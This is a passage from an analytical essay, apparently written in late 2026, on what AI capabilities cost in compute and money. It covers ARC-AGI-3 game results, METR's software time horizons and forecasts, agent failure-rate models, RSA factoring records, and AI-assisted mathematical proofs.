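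Suppose a model uses 5,000 tokens on its first move, while it works out the rules of a game, and 500 on each later move. A game of 100 moves takes 54,500 tokens if the model remembers its reasoning, but 500,000 if it has to start again every time. Testing the model through an interface that discards its reasoning between moves can therefore greatly overestimate the computing power the game needs.

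Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the standard interface, which compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and one that lets each model manage its memory as its developer intended.

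### Why more thinking can cost less

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Standard interface | Model keeps its own working state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
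| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

When the model kept its working state, each increase in effort lowered the total cost, probably because it reduced the number of moves by more than it raised the cost of each move. For example, a model that spends $4 a move and wins in 60 moves costs $240, while one that spends $2 a move but needs 200 moves costs $400. Extra moves also lengthen the record that the model has to read before its next move.

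The pattern is less regular with the standard interface, where low effort scored worse than no effort and cost less. The test stops a game when the model has used five times as many moves on a level as humans did, so a model that fails early costs less to run.

On games the model solved with both interfaces at the same effort, the second, which kept the working state, used 49% fewer tokens and so cost less. The score gap persists in newer models. Faisal reports 100% and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 97.5% and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

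### People, moves and cheaper players

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $342 a game. ARC Prize paid human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. Each finished game therefore cost about $18 if all ten succeeded and $69 if only two did. On these figures, the AI was still 5 to 19 times as expensive as the human testers.

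ARC Prize also puts the cost of the electricity a human brain uses at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Human pay is the fairer comparison, because the price of an AI model covers chips and staff as well as electricity.

At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of moves, because even an AI able to finish a game would need much more exploration. ARC Prize now finds that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people, though brute-force methods still waste moves.

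The score counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. Developers can use more computation to make up for less experience of the game, just as they can trade training for search in Hex. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can learn a game from very few moves, but the computation costs hundreds of dollars.

Cheap repeats have already begun. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July 2026 score of 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 a game. This is weak evidence, because the system's maker reported the score and anyone can study the public games beforehand. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

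The offline contest is a stricter test. Frieder's version 3 system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one workstation graphics card for nine hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $18, about a thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra's runs cost. The contest's winner scored 72.56% on hidden games. Both scores are above GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard interface, but far below its 99.9%. The contest systems are also specialised, whereas GPT-6 Astra is a general model.

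### Which versions are routine

| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs less than a person | Yes | Yes | Specialised systems only |
| Runs on a consumer device | At modest scores | At low scores | Not quite |
| A small team can rebuild it | Yes | Yes | At about 75% |
| Reliable without checking | No | No | Yes, at a high price |

Version 2 passes the cost test by a wide margin. At $30 an hour, five minutes of a person's time per puzzle costs $2.50. The average tester solves 60% of the puzzles, so each correct answer costs a little over $4. DeepSeek's model has about the same success rate and costs 4 cents.

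In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on a single gaming card in an hour and a half. The whole run cost 67 cents. The method scored 44% on version 1 but only 7% on version 2. Frieder's version 3 system uses a card that fits in a desktop computer, though few households would buy that card.

The contest winners published their programs, so a small team can rebuild them if it is allowed to start from an open-weight model. Training a model from scratch is much harder. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, trained this way, that scored 35.69% on version 2.

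The versions rank in the opposite order on reliability, because success is easier to confirm in version 3 than in version 1. Even the 96% system gets one version 1 puzzle in 25 wrong, and a rule that fits every example can still give the wrong answer for the test grid. In version 3, the game shows when the player has won a level, so nobody has to check the result.

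## Software tasks: compute and the length of work AI can finish

A program can check many software tasks as easily as it can detect a win in an ARC game. But software tasks vary far more in size, from picking the right file out of four to months of development. METR measures their size by the time a skilled person would need. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

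### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six of them, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, a 56-minute task, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours each.

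METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For most of the others, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience and paid bonuses for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

AI agents then attempt each task about eight times. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it run commands and use other tools. METR fits a curve to its success rate:

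*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the Elo curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of the opponent's rating. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

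A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
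| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The GPT-4 figure comes from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The figures for the two Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last row comes from METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

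Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second.

The 2025 paper gave some warning of this. Extending its long-run trend from o3 gives a horizon of about 13 hours by November 2026. Using the 143-day doubling time suggested by models from 2024 alone gives 31 hours. The faster trend was much closer, although Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in estimates from so few recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which looked too low when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February but now looks quite good.

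These comparisons are rough because METR changed the tasks. Its January collection included 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the January collection. The 27-hour figure is based on new, harder tasks, so part of the rise since February may come from the change in tasks.

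### What ten times the compute buys

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share a training method and differ mainly in compute, so the comparison separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Time horizon, the length of work a model can finish, rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar exponent in both families.

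Their figures imply that ten times the training compute gives a horizon about three times as long. They find that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which would be about 3.3-fold a year on METR's long-run trend. They also estimate that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates, effective compute would have grown 11.6-fold a year. If an 11.6-fold increase makes the horizon 3.3 times as long, a tenfold increase makes it 3.1 times as long.

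The growth rates in the background section allow a similar calculation. If horizons grow by a factor of *G* a year and effective compute by a factor of *E*, ten times as much effective compute multiplies the horizon by 10^(ln *G* / ln *E*).

| Horizon trend | *G* | *E* | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 3.3 | 15 | 2.7× |
| 2024 models only | 5.9 | 15 | 4.5× |
| November 2026 | 10 | 50 | 3.9× |

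The last row uses Epoch AI's more recent guess that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With the older threefold figure, the gain would be 7.1. The other estimates run from about three to five, but they all rest on little data. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points from two families and inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. Their curves also levelled off somewhat at the top. The calculation in the table assumes that effective compute explains all the growth in horizons.

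On these estimates, going from a one-day task to a month-long one requires about 160 to 590 times as much effective compute. A working month is about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour days. The lower figure applies if each tenfold increase in compute makes the horizon four times longer, and the higher figure applies if it makes the horizon three times longer.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues use the same relation to ask what would happen if developers could no longer increase compute so quickly. Their model has two equations. The first makes the horizon *Y* depend on effective compute, with *C* for training compute and *A* for algorithmic efficiency:

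*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

The second describes how research improves algorithms:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*φ*) *E*^*λ*

In this equation *E* is the compute developers use for experiments, *λ* sets how much experiments help, and *φ* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*φ* times the growth rate of *E*. If *F* is a power law with exponent *γ*, and developers keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then

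growth rate of *Y* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*φ*) × growth rate of compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. When compute grows more slowly, developers have less of it for training and also discover fewer ways to use it well.

The model assumes that only experimental compute limits research. It therefore rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems improve algorithms quickly without more compute, which matters greatly in forecasts of automated research. If human researchers also contribute, the result holds only if their number grows at a similar rate to compute.

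Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will be able to finish month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 based on the simple trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that milestone later, so more of the progress toward it happens at the slower rate. For example, if growth halved in 2028, a milestone expected in 2030 would slip two years to 2032, while one expected in 2034 would slip six years to 2040.

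Recent progress makes these dates look too late. Going from 27 hours to 167, or about a month of work, takes 2.6 doublings. That is about nine months at the November 2026 rate and 18 months at the old one. At either rate, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks before or around the time the projected slowdown begins. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it would reach a month in spring 2028 at the new rate and in autumn 2029 at the old one. A seven-year delay would now require a much earlier or sharper slowdown.

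The acceleration also fits the model poorly, since horizons now double almost twice as fast but growth in training compute hasn't sped up comparably. This may be partly because developers moved compute into reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute and can't expand as quickly. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

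### A half-life for agents

Most users need an agent to succeed much more often than half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human time a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element:

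*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

and the length of task it completes with probability *p* is

*t* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

If an agent completes half of 10-hour tasks, it should complete 80% of tasks lasting 3.2 hours (10 × 0.322), 90% of those lasting about an hour and a half, and 99% of those lasting just under nine minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so the agent would complete only a quarter of 20-hour tasks.

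This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps that all had to succeed, and if agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Ord found that the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

But the two curves differ for short and very long tasks. The table compares them for an agent with a 10-hour horizon. For METR's curve, *β* is 0.86, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

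| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 88% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 80% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% | 73% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 23% |

If METR's curve is closer to the truth, a buyer who used Ord's formula would overestimate AI's chance of finishing short jobs and underestimate its chance of finishing long ones.

Horizons at very high reliability are the hardest to estimate. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the constant-rate formula gives a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, while METR's curve gives about 8 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length roughly two years after the 50% horizon did.

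### Does the failure rate fall?

Later evidence has favoured a falling failure rate. One sign of this was already in the 2025 data, where people succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Ord says a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but his own squaring rule gives 0.4%, so people beat the prediction by more than he suggested.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes two later analyses. Hamilton fitted curves of the form *p* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*), where a *κ* of 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower value means the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found a *κ* of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord then changed his mind, concluding that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

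However, a failure rate that falls across tasks doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the rest. It would complete 72% of two-hour tasks, 56% of four-hour tasks and 41% of eight-hour tasks. If the overall failure rate were constant, an agent that completed 72% of two-hour tasks would complete 51% of four-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The combined rate falls, despite a constant rate within each task, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easier ones. Zhao proves that METR's curve with *β* at or below 1 is consistent with a constant or even a rising failure rate within each task.

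Tasks of similar length differ a great deal in how difficult they are for AI. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that repeated runs all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas METR's fitted curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

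Repeated runs can help separate the explanations. If the failure rate within each task is constant, four runs of the same task all succeed as often as one run of a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be four times shorter than the single-run horizon. Merlet Echavarría's analysis, which Zhao cites, found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises as the agent works.

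Even that conclusion assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with two open reasoning models on an artificial task in which every step could be checked. In all four experiments, the models made more mistakes on the same first steps when asked for twice as many steps. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Real software work may differ, but the experiments make it unsafe to infer how an agent fails from success rates alone.

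For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the differences between tasks matter more than the shape of the curve. Running the agent again is a good way to raise the success rate on a task with mixed results, but it wastes money on a task the agent always fails. The background section's formula for the cost of a success works for a single task but can be badly misleading when applied to an average over many.

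### What longer tasks cost

Ord has also argued that AI agents can finish longer tasks partly because developers are rapidly increasing their spending on inference. If so, progress should slow when the cost of running an agent approaches the wage of a person doing the same job.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that longer tasks cost more for people too. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $5. If a later agent does a ten-hour task for $50, it still costs 5% as much as the person, and developers could keep extending the horizon this way indefinitely. If the later agent needs $500, it costs 50% as much, and another tenfold rise in that percentage would make it more expensive than the person.

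Redwood Research expects the cost of using a given model to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the model nears its limit. A better model can handle longer tasks before this faster rise begins. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from this kind of improvement, with exceptions such as mathematics olympiads, where developers learned to make good use of much more compute. The charts in its post use invented data, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

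Gundlach and colleagues' price data offer a partial test, because the cost of having a person answer a fixed benchmark doesn't grow. Running leading models on the same tests has become more expensive, which is the kind of spending Ord describes. But software scores improved almost as fast when the researchers held that cost fixed, so most of the gain didn't depend on the extra spending. This supports Redwood Research's view, though the software result is based on few prices.

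The ARC games give Ord a better case, because GPT-6 Astra's bill there had already passed the cost of the human testers.

A Redwood Research reader suggested a more direct test for METR's tasks, checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. At the November rate, spending per task could grow tenfold a year without raising the agent's cost relative to a person's.

The ceiling is fairly high. At $100 an hour, a 27-hour task costs $2,700, enough to rent an H100 for 1,350 hours at $2 an hour. At the background section's example rate of about 500 tokens per second of chip time, the H100 would produce about 2.4 billion tokens. An agent that wrote 50 million tokens would use 2% of that budget. The true share would be higher because agents repeatedly reread their own work, larger models use more compute per token, and providers charge more than their costs. Developers may therefore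 have room for a few more large increases in spending on long tasks, but each increase permanently reduces the room left.

### What human time captures

How long a person takes to finish one of METR's tasks is a good predictor of how often AI succeeds at it. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of that time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success rates.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that it mostly does, but that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold. They also calculated each model's general ability directly from its results, without converting it to human time.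 After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's horizons, so the trend in horizons may reflect general ability as much as length of work.

The times people take to finish the tasks are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of tasks use an expert's estimate because METR lacked enough valid attempts. METR also ignores failed attempts, so a hard task that only the quickest people finish looks shorter than it should. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures lengthens horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the task times as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend.

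The measured time horizon also depends on which people are timed. On problems from one of METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A ten-hour horizon therefore describes work that would take a newcomer ten hours but might take an experienced employee one or two.

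### What human time misses

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even though they would take one person a thousand hours, because a thousand people or AI agents could share the work. A long task in METR's sense, such as repairing a system where every fix reveals a new fault, has parts that depend on each other. Many real jobs fall somewhere in between, and their total length is a poor guide to how hard they are.

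Some quick tasks are hard for machines for reasons other than length. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. Among tasks that take people more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour, because the agents had trouble seeing and using the screen. Nguyen and Fithian cite other studies, on video understanding and on a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI success.

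Most work is also less clearly specified than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. METR later found that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program tests whether it runs.

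Tasks that require judgement may be even harder for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These differences can add up to a large gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as figures from inside Google. At those ratios, an apparent horizon of ten hours would correspond to about 15 to 18 minutes of real work.

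Much of that gap could come from how the companies measure time. If they use the hours their own experienced staff would need, METR's contractor comparison alone would explain a factor of 5 to 18. Messiness, stricter judging and errors in the extrapolation would then have to explain the remaining factor of roughly 2 to 8. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict, which a fixed difference in how time is measured can't explain.

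### Combining several features

Measuring how long a task takes people is very expensive when the task takes weeks, and impossible when nobody has solved it. To avoid the expense, *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. This makes it cheaper to extend the time scale to new benchmarks, but the method would give the wrong human time for a task that is quick for people and hard for models.

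Another approach is to predict a task's difficulty from several features. Nguyen and Fithian's 2026 model combines human time with task family, and they note that their method works with any recordable feature. A fuller model might add how messy the task is, how much background knowledge it needs, whether a program can check the result, and how much of the work the agent has to do through a screen.

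Suppose that in such a model the odds of failure rise with human time as in METR's curve, with a *β* of 0.86, and that messiness multiplies them by four at any length. A messy one-hour task would then be as hard for an agent as a clean five-hour task, since 5^0.86 is about 4. A company could estimate how an agent would do on its own work by scoring the work on both features, without assuming that tasks of the same length are equally hard. The model would also show whether messiness mattered less for newer AI models.

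More features also make it easier to fit past results by luck. METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, and an AI model tends to succeed or fail at tasks in the same family together, so 16 messiness scores could easily fit chance patterns in this set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian guard against this by fitting their models to some families and testing them on others. Any set of features should pass the same test, and ideally predict results on a company's real projects, before anyone uses it to forecast which work AI will take over.

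## Open mathematics and code-breaking: what a problem's statement reveals

Human working time can't measure the difficulty of a problem that no person has solved, but sometimes the problem's statement is enough to estimate how much computation it needs. For example, people can estimate the computation needed to split a 300-digit number into its prime factors before they start, but nobody can do the same for an open conjecture, a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved. In 2026 people using AI broke records for factoring large numbers and proved several famous conjectures.

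### Factoring large numbers

RSA encryption works because multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. The fastest known method for factoring large numbers is the number field sieve, which looks for a difference of two squares. For example, 8,051 is 90² − 7², so it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. For large numbers, the program first collects a vast set of smaller numbers that have only small prime factors, a step called sieving. It then solves a huge system of equations to find which of them multiply to give suitable squares.

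Mathematicians know how often numbers of a given size have only small prime factors, so they can estimate the work from the length alone. For a number *n*, it grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

The exponent depends on the number's length through ln *n*, which is 0.693 times the number of bits. It is 54.8 for an 829-bit number and 56.7 for an 896-bit one, a difference of about 1.9, so the longer number needs e^1.9, or roughly 6.7 times, as much work.

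The formula predicts ratios more accurately than absolute amounts, so a forecast needs one measured run to start from. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that factoring the 829-bit number RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. The other rows are scaled from that figure.

| Length | Work compared with 829 bits | Core-years on the 2020 processors |
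|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | 2,700 (measured) |
| 862 bits | 2.6 | 6,900 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 | 18,000 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 | 540,000 |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion | 600 trillion |

Small trials support this kind of scaling. In *RSA_numbers*, Stamm-Wilbrandt reports that one home processor took 1.5 hours to factor a 100-digit number and 13.7 hours to factor a 110-digit one. He used the program msieve, which normally runs an older method called the quadratic sieve. Given the time for the shorter number, that method's formula predicts 13.1 hours for the longer one. Cryptographers depend on such forecasts. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* explains that researchers use record computations to recommend safe key lengths, currently at least 2,048 bits.

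### Forty quadrillion years

In 1977 Martin Gardner published a message in his magazine column on mathematics, encrypted with a 129-digit number now called RSA-129. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that breaking it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers broke it in 1994, after eight months, using computers linked by the internet. They used the quadratic sieve, which dates from 1981, and needed about 5,000 MIPS-years (one MIPS-year is a million instructions a second for a year).

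Much of the algorithmic improvement usually given as the reason for the failed forecast had already happened. In their 1978 paper on RSA, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman gave exp(√(ln *n* × ln ln *n*)) as the number of steps needed by the fastest factoring method they knew. For RSA-129, this comes to about 19,000 years at a million steps a second. The famous estimate was two trillion times higher, so it was evidently based on a far slower method.

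A forecast made shortly before the volunteers finished factoring RSA-129 would have been very accurate. *General Purpose Factoring Records* lists 830 MIPS-years for factoring a 120-digit number in June 1993. Scaling up that figure with the 1978 formula gives 4,400 MIPS-years for RSA-129.

### The records of September 2026

RSA-250 remained the factoring record from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 16 days later, and that both men used AI coding agents to adapt open-source factoring software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Scientific American reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, though it mentioned conflicting reports from Devin,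 the agent his company develops.

The agents didn't find a method with a better formula. At the long-run growth rate of 1.3 times a year, a dollar bought about 5.6 times as much computation in September 2026 as in February 2020, which would nearly have paid for the 896-bit record on RSA-250's budget. The agents mainly saved programming time, which may be why one person could now attempt a job that had recently needed a research team.

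Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit one. Weis thinks many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now do it. Someone with the budget used to factor RSA-250 would have to wait 66 years to factor a 2,048-bit number, even if hardware kept improving at the recent rate of 1.49 times a year.

All of this assumes that the number field sieve remains the best method, and nobody has proved that it will. A large quantum computer would factor much faster. Beliefs about the least work a problem requires can also be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture researchers had used to argue that many problems have no fast solution. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental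 rule of computer science?* that this does not give a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

The cost of running a known attack can be calculated in advance, but no formula predicts the cost of finding a new one. Willison (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens in the summer of 2026 when it used Claude to discover weaknesses in cryptographic systems.

### What the 2026 proofs cost

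AI companies have published far less about the cost of proofs than factoring teams publish about their records.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | What is known about time or compute |
|---|---|---|
| August | Ten long-standing problems | Under $2,000 each |
| August | Riemann hypothesis, failed attempt | 31 million output tokens |
| September | Euler equations | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens |
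| October | 372 problems out of about 4,000 | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro each, on average |
| October | Local smoothing | Found on 18 October; no compute figure found |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, proof | About six weeks; compute not disclosed |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | No compute figure found |

The fullest account is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used for a similar estimate, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model and hasn't published what it costs to run, but executives put the total in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution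 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without the viscosity term, so the two questions look almost the same when written down. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler question in about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes question took up to 880,000, even though the agents working on it started with the Euler solution. The comparison is a little uneven because the Navier–Stokes proof allows an outside force on the fluid and the Euler proof doesn't.

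The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the primes are spaced. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that he hasn't disclosed how much computing power he used.

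We can estimate the minimum cost of producing the proof from its length. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At ten tokens a line, writing it out once would take 170 million tokens, or $8,500 at the GPT-6 Astra price. The search for the proof probably cost many times more.

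Local smoothing is a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI found a proof and had a Lean version of it the next day. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of it on 23 November.

The price of a success also leaves out the failed attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the August results a selection. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeats a rumour that there were about 500 attempts in all. If the rumour is right and each attempt cost $2,000, the ten successes cost $100,000 each.

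OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of three hours per result, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, dividing the cost of all 4,000 attempts among the 372 problems gives $1,100 to $11,000 each. OpenAI describes only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which raises the estimate to about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

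The averages also leave out the most compute-intensive work. One October result ruled out zeros from a quarter of the region where the Riemann hypothesis was still in doubt. OpenAI said the result didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

### Problems with known answers

Olympiad problems and routine research calculations lie between these extremes. No formula gives the computing power they need, but people have solved many similar problems, so a buyer can measure the average on a sample.

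At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and took up to three days on one of them. A year later, OpenAI's model solved five within the two four-and-a-half-hour sessions that students get, according to Scientific American. The Decoder reports that OpenAI didn't reveal the cost per problem. Without that figure, we can't infer from the shorter time how much the compute fell, because a company can run many attempts in parallel.

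*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each well defined and typically about a day's work or less for a world expert. The model got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. At $100 an hour, an eight-hour day of an expert's time costs $800. Several of the model's answers looked wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions.

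Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. At that rate, a $6.5 million job would cost $1,000 after 3.4 years. But the Navier–Stokes question doesn't need to be settled again, and a buyer can't tell from the statement of the next open problem whether solving it will cost $1,000 or $6.5 million.

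### Why a short statement hides the cost

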